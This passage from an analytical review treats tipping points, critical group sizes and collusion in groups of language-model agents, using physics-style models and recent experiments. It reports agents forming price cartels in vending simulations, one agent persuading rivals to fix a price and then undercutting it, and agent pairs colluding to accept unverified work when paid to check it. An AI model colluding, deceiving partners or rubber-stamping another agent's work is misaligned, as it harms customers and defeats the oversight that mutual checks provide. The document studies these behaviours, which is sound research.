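The group's history also mattered while committed agents were present. The researchers gradually moved from 30 committed agents on one side to 30 on the other, then back again. With the same number of committed agents on the same side, the group could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the change. But if one step means one agent's choice, as elsewhere in the paper, each agent chose only about once between changes, so a group that was merely slow to respond would have shown a similar pattern. The persistence of the group's opinion after the committed agents left is stronger evidence of two stable states.

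A stronger majority force makes a group harder to overturn but makes the change last longer. In the same theory, a group without bias tips when the number of committed agents reaches about 10% of the number of regular agents at β = 1.5, and about 19% at β = 2. Small groups can tip with fewer, because random fluctuations can add to the committed agents' influence.

Some groups of language models have only one stable state and return to it after committed agents leave. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss a borderline security alert. The copies met in pairs, received points for matching each other, and remembered five past meetings. With no committed agents, the copies dismissed the alert about 53% of the time. With six agents committed to dismissing it, the others did so about 69% of the time.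 When fresh copies replaced the committed agents, the rate returned to 53%, whether the committed agents had been present for 5 rounds or 30.

Magistrali and Shani had predicted this recovery from how the copies behaved before any committed agents joined. If the rate of dismissal that a copy saw rose by 10 percentage points, its own rate rose by at most about 9 points. Because each response was smaller than the change that caused it, a shift in the group's behaviour faded once its cause was gone. The margin of error for that maximum runs from about 8 points to just over 10, so the measurements do not quite rule out a second stable state. The researchers calculated that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise the maximum slightly above 10, but they did not run groups at that setting.

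The average response depended on the share of committed agents and hardly on group size. With half of the agents committed, the others dismissed the alert 69%, 68% and 67% of the time in groups of 12, 24 and 48.

Smaller groups did appear to flip more often. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least 75% of its uncommitted agents were choosing to dismiss at the end of three rounds in a row. With no committed agents, one of eight groups of 12 met this test, as did three of eight in a repeat, but none of the six groups of 24 or four groups of 48 did. The small groups met the test by chance, even though their average behaviour had not changed.

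Because agents come in whole numbers, the test was also stricter with five committed agents than with four. In a group of 12 with four committed agents, six of the other eight (75%) had to be dismissing the alert. With five, it was six of the other seven (86%). Within 20 rounds, four committed agents captured all four of their groups, while five captured only two of four. The samples are tiny, and the stricter requirement could explain part of the apparent drop.

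### Larger societies and smaller harmful shares

None of these experiments shows how the critical number of committed agents changes over a wide range of group sizes. *WolfSociety* does this for a simulated financial market with 100 to 2,000 agents, some of them harmful. In the main scenario, the harmful agents promote an asset and then sell it. The society collapses if, within 30 days, their messages spread widely and either prices or the ease of trading are severely disrupted. The researchers estimated the harmful share at which collapse was as likely as not:

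| Agents in the society | Critical harmful share | Critical number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 |

Some of the numbers are not whole because the researchers interpolated between the shares they tested. Larger societies collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents, but needed more harmful agents in total. A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage as the society grew.

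A single harmful agent also mattered less in a larger society. With 100 agents, the chance of collapse rose from 10% to 90% when the harmful share grew by 2.4 percentage points, or two to three agents. With 500 agents, the same rise took about nine more harmful agents.

The researchers summarised the trend by fitting

critical share ∝ N^(−0.222)

At an exponent of −0.222, doubling the society reduces the critical share by about 14% and raises the critical number by about 71%. The share would stay the same at every size if the exponent were 0, and the number would if it were −1.

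This exponent is not evidence about how language models respond to group size, because most of the agents followed fixed rules. At most five agents in the society of 100 and ten in the society of 2,000 used a language model. Runs without language models showed a similar trend.

The size of the exponent, 0.222, is also uncertain. It comes from six society sizes, with 12 runs for each combination of size and harmful share. For the two largest sizes, the estimated critical share was the highest share tested. Leaving out the society of 2,000 reduces the size of the exponent to 0.176. Lowering the cut-offs for collapse by 20% reduces it to 0.155, while lowering them by 10% raises it to 0.268. A simple contagion model over the same range of sizes gave 0.692. There is therefore little reason to expect the same value in other markets or in societies of a million agents.

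Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than increasing the group from 200 to 2,000 agents did.

### How long the two states last

The ant model and strong majority-following can both give a group two long-lasting states, but adding agents affects them in opposite ways.

In the ant model, the two states exist only in groups smaller than r/ε, the rate of copying divided by the rate of unprompted switching. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade calculated how long a group takes to go from unanimity on one option to unanimity on the other. Well below the critical size, the average time is approximately

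1/ε + 2(N − 1)/r

The first term is much larger, so the time hardly depends on N. With r = 1 and ε = 0.001, the critical size is 1,000. The switch then takes about 1,020 units of time for 10 agents and 1,100 for 50.

Under strong majority-following, a group has to pass through an even split to change sides. How long this takes depends mainly on how rare an even split is. At β = 1.5 with no bias, the stable lead is m = 0.859, so about 93% of agents hold the majority option. The majority force favours this state over an even split by a factor of e^(0.553N), where 0.553 is βm²/2. Working against it, there are many more ways to divide a group evenly than to put 93% of it on one side. For each agent, the logarithm of the number of ways is 0.693 for the even split and 0.255 for the lopsided one. The net exponent per agent is

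0.553 + 0.255 − 0.693 = 0.115

and the lifetime of each state therefore grows roughly as exp(0.115N). The actual time also depends on how often agents choose and on multipliers that grow much more slowly with N.

| Group size | Ant model, average time to switch (r = 1, ε = 0.001) | Strong majority-following, lifetime factor (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,020 | 3 |
| 50 | about 1,100 | 300 |
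| 200 | about 1,400 | 10 billion |

If the lifetime without this factor were one hour, a majority would last about three hours among 10 agents, nearly two weeks among 50 and more than a million years among 200. Adding copies therefore makes the states created by strong majority-following last longer. In the ant model, adding copies at first barely changes how long a switch takes, and past 1,000 agents the two states disappear. Switching times rise steeply above that size only because large groups are hardly ever unanimous.

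The same difference applies to how long a change lasts once the committed agents are gone. In the ant model with ε = 0.001, the average lead halves about every 350 units of time, whatever the size of the group. Under strong majority-following, the new majority can last as long as the old one would have.

Even a slight bias greatly shortens the time a disfavoured majority lasts. Suppose β is still 1.5, but agents who see an even split choose their preferred option 54% of the time. The exponent for the disfavoured state then falls from 0.115 to 0.058, which for 200 agents reduces the factor from 10 billion to about 100,000. A small error in measuring a model's bias can therefore make a prediction of how long a majority will last wrong by orders of magnitude.

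These lifetimes can make a gradual change look like a critical size, even though nothing in the agents' behaviour changes at that size. Suppose a researcher can observe switching only when the lifetime factor is below 1,000. At β = 1.5 with no bias, groups of up to about 60 agents would switch during the experiment, and larger groups would appear permanently stuck. If the experiment ran a thousand times as long, the apparent critical size would be about 120.

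The critical number of committed agents can depend on the time limit in the same way. Most of the naming-game thresholds for Llama and Claude were measured by whether a group flipped within 30 rounds. Passaro and colleagues look for the smallest share of committed agents that flips the group in at least half of the runs before the simulation ends. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, where copies could read one another's reasons, six committed agents captured two of eight groups within 20 rounds and six of eight within 60.

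An experiment's time limit should matter less in large groups that have two stable states. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that a committed minority above the threshold converts a group in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below the threshold, the group converts only through a random fluctuation, and the wait for one grows exponentially with size. In a small group, that wait may be short enough for a minority below the threshold to succeed before the experiment ends.

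It is unknown how long collusion would have lasted in the pricing experiments, because Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices had settled. The high price among four copies might have lasted a few hundred more rounds, or far longer than any market would exist.

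## Where the comparison with molecules fails for deployed agents

Calculations of how long a collective state lasts assume that the agents stay the same throughout. Small-number theory makes five such assumptions: individuals follow fixed rules, have no memory, meet at random, belong to a group whose membership is constant, and don't anticipate how others will react. Molecules and model ants nearly meet these assumptions, but deployed AI agents can break all five, which can remove a critical size, move it or make it unpredictable.

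### Five assumptions that agents can break

Unlike molecules, agents interact by rules that change whenever a provider updates the model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which language models operate competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Both models faced two rivals, so collusion disappeared without any change in the number of sellers. However, the rivals were different models in the two cases, which may explain some of the difference.

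In the ant model, an update to the agents moves the critical size, r/ε, by changing one or both rates. Frequent updates could also make the critical size meaningless, because it is a property of the group's long-run distribution. With r = 1 and ε = 0.001, a small group takes about 1,000 units of time to switch sides. If the provider updated the agents every 200 units, no version would run long enough for the group to reach its long-run distribution.

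Memory can remove the critical size altogether. Agents that copy one random member per round, but pick the other option with probability q = 0.01, lose their two unanimous states above about 98 agents. Suppose instead that each agent remembers its last three observations and picks whichever option appears more often, with the same 1% chance of doing the opposite. If a share x of the group uses option A, and this share changes slowly, an agent picks A with probability

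q + (1 − 2q)(3x² − 2x³)

At an even split, the slope of this curve is 1.5(1 − 2q), which is 1.47 for q = 0.01. This slope acts as the majority force, and because it is above 1, a slight majority grows in a group of any size. The group settles with about 99% of its agents on one side, and adding agents makes this majority last longer. The same happens for any q below one sixth, although the majority shrinks as q rises. Remembering two more observations is therefore enough to turn ant-like copying into strong majority-following.

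Memory can also keep collusion going after its cause has gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured accepting the work. Once a pair had begun to accept unverified work, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under new conditions. Pairs kept colluding even after learning that the reward had stopped. Wiping their memory ended collusion in every history, but partial memory often sustained it. So two groups with the same size and incentives can behave differently if their members remember different things.

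Random mixing is the assumption that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents form 50 markets of 20. With r = 1 and ε = 0.02, the critical size is 50, so each market has two peaks even though the population is far above that size. If a share s of all copying is from agents in other markets, and those markets are evenly split overall, this outside influence acts like extra unprompted switching. The critical size for one market becomes

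r(1 − s)/(ε + rs/2)

The critical size is 50 agents when s is zero, 21 when it is 5% and 13 when it is 10%. A market of 20 would therefore lose its two peaks somewhere between 5% and 10% without gaining any agents, because contact between markets lowers the critical size here.

Changes in membership have a similar effect. If fresh copies replace existing ones at rate μ per agent, and each newcomer starts with a random option, half of the replacements change the option held. The critical size therefore falls from r/ε to r/(ε + μ/2). With r = 1, ε = 0.001 and μ = 0.01, it falls from 1,000 agents to 167. The critical size hardly changes if newcomers copy a member before their first choice.

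Newcomers to a colluding group may learn to collude. When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair and removed the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in some cases, but the newcomer never did. When the reward stayed in place, collusion formed again, even if the newcomer was a different model. Q-learning pricing programs, by contrast, stop colluding when they meet a new rival, so replacing one seller might end collusion among them but only interrupt it among language models.

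Foresight is the hardest of the five differences to fit into the theory. Bichler and colleagues point out that a language-model seller may pass up a profitable undercut because it expects its rival to lower prices in response. A fifth seller could therefore change the others' behaviour before it has changed any price, because of what they expect it to do. The critical size cannot be predicted from current behaviour alone, since agents that respond identically to today's prices may have different expectations.

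Foresight can also produce cycles. In some of Bichler and colleagues' two-seller markets, one agent kept returning to a high price and the other kept undercutting it. The distribution of prices in such a market could have two peaks even if the market does not have two long-lasting states. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to look at the order of the prices as well as how often each occurs.

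### What else changes when a copy joins

Adding an agent usually changes its surroundings too. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated cars on a circular road 230 metres long. Copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash set the target speeds of some cars, and a standard traffic formula controlled the rest. With 10 cars on the road, stop-and-go waves did not appear at any share of model-controlled cars. With 22, they appeared once that share reached about 23%, or five cars.

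Qi and Guan attribute this to density, though it looks like an effect of group size. Going from 10 cars to 22 on the same road shrinks the average gap between them from 18.5 metres to 6. Doubling both the cars to 44 and the road to 460 metres would leave the gap at 6 metres. Each car also responds to the one directly ahead, so the cars don't mix at random.

At least five things change when a market goes from four pricing copies to five, and each needs its own control:

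| What changes | From four copies to five | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The standard deviation of the average falls by 11% | Keep four copies, but average several draws for each price |
| Temptation to undercut | The one-round gain at the monopoly price rises from 77% to 103% | Place sellers in a ring where each competes only with its two neighbours |
| Watching rivals | Each copy has four rivals to watch instead of three | Alert every copy to every price cut |
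| Prompt length | Up to 500 past prices instead of 400 | Give every copy a summary of fixed length that includes rivals' prices |
| Rounding | A quarter of the group means two agents instead of one | Compare only group sizes that divide by four |

A researcher can separate the effect of noise from that of incentives by averaging several of the model's price draws. If each of four sellers charges the average of five independent draws, the group's average price varies as little as that of 20 sellers making single draws, but each seller still has only three rivals. If collusion then weakened as it does in larger groups, the reduction in noise would be a likely cause. However, averaging can create prices the model would never choose, such as 1.75 from a mixture of 1.50 and 2.00, so the researcher would need to check for this separately.

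Keeping demand per seller constant does not fully control for adding sellers, because it does not offset the change in the percentage gain from undercutting. In the market of Keppo and colleagues, raising total demand by 19% would let each of five sellers earn as much at the monopoly price as each of four did. But it would also raise the profit from the best undercut by 19%, so the percentage gain from undercutting with five sellers would stay at 103%. Arranging sellers in a ring keeps that gain constant because each seller has two direct rivals, however many sellers there are.

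Prices come in whole units too, and this can create a critical number. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Arena game in which three sellers each paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately cut its own to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

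With one-cent steps, undercutting costs almost nothing and pays in a market of any size. Suppose instead that prices could move only in 50-cent steps, with the cheapest seller getting every customer. Undercutting would then reduce the margin from 65 cents to 15. In a group of four, each seller earns an average of 16.25 cents for every bottle the group sells at the shared price, but would earn only 15 by undercutting. In a group of five, the average falls to 13 cents, while undercutting would still earn 15. Adding the fifth seller would therefore make undercutting more profitable than keeping the shared price in a single round, even if no agent acted at random or misread a price.

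### How many agents interact in practice

A single negotiation may involve only two agents, however many are deployed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, Claude agents bargained over items that participants later exchanged in person. One agent offered a painting for $10, and another asked if the price was flexible.

Agents can also reduce N by working separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game together. As groups grew, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed code changes became part of the shared program. The drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts because each agent kept to its own files. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and eighty can form 3,160, but few of those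 pairs interact if the agents rarely touch one another's work.

The business simulations of 2026 mostly involved three or four sellers. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, and Futurism also reported the cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in later games with three sellers, only Claude Fable 5 started price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

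Agreements between these sellers were fragile. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Counting cartels therefore overstates how long customers paid the agreed prices. The games show that small groups can form cartels, but because they mixed different models, they cannot show how many identical copies could sustain one.

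Anthropic tested a wider range of sizes, placing three to eight agents with the same costs in a pricing game. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic doesn't name the model. It also doesn't compare results by size, so there could still be a threshold between three and eight agents. The speed of the agreements suggests that communication matters. Unlike molecules, agents can propose a price floor, so they may not need a lucky sequence of high prices to start colluding.

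According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, most evidence on collusion and herding comes from simulations, and few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. One firm's records would not provide enough evidence, because they don't show what its rivals' agents were doing.

Even a complete record of high prices could leave it unclear whether agents colluded. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Markets of language-model agents came less close to the competitive equilibrium than markets of people did, with large differences between model families. A price can therefore differ from the competitive level because the agents failed to find that level, without any collusion.

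### Network shape

Agents may not mix at random, but *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found that the pattern of their connections had little effect on what groups ended up believing. The study fitted rules to the answers of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, then used those rules to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. In each of 30 rounds, every agent responded to one random neighbour. Neither the number of neighbours nor the network's connectivity helped to explain the final average belief.

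Live groups of 12 agents gave a similar result. Changing the network moved their final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the simulations, changing only the wording of messages moved the final belief by as much as 0.85 for one model.

The likely reason is that each exchange tended to push the agents' beliefs in a direction that depended on the model and the claim, rather than just averaging them. Over many rounds, this bias led most groups to the same beliefs, so the network connecting the agents had much less effect on the outcome.

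This result does not rule out that network shape affects critical sizes. Where two words could both become stable conventions, Passaro and colleagues found that limiting each agent to four partners occasionally changed which word won. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, having more neighbours changed how agents read the group, but this could not happen in the 10,000-agent simulations because those agents read one message at a time. In a market, connections also determine which agents can take customers from each other, which has no counterpart in a discussion of factual claims.

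### Groups of people and agents

Adding agents to a group of people can reverse an effect more than once. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs wrote descriptions separately, then saw each other's text and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers replaced some of the people with copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and measured how similar the group's final descriptions were:

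| Agents in the group of 24 | Share of agents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than the people's, and the agents changed theirs less. The group with three agents settled on a human style of description, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards the people's, but agreement recovered only when agents formed a large majority. The group with that large majority used words such as "triangle" and "square", and its human members agreed less with the final description.

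The low point at eight agents is not a general critical number. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller version of the model, similarity with eight agents was 0.73, higher than in the group without agents. The total number of people and agents stayed at 24, so every added agent replaced a person, and the results cannot separate the effect of the number of agents from that of their share. The condition with the smallest share of agents had only three in total, which suggests that each condition had a single group. Some of the changes in similarity could therefore be chance differences between groups.

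### Which recent models researchers have tested at several sizes

Tests that vary group size cover some recent models, but rarely in markets:

| Task | Models | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Building software together | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Mythos Preview | 10 to 80 agents |
| Following a majority | Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | One agent reading lists of different lengths |
| Choosing opinions | GPT-5 mini | 20 to 500 agents |
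| Cooperation games, played by code the models wrote | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 to 256 players |
| Setting prices | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 and 3 sellers |

The Arena games covered newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, but only with three sellers. Cahyono tested GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only in pairs. None of these studies varied the group size for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in December 2026.
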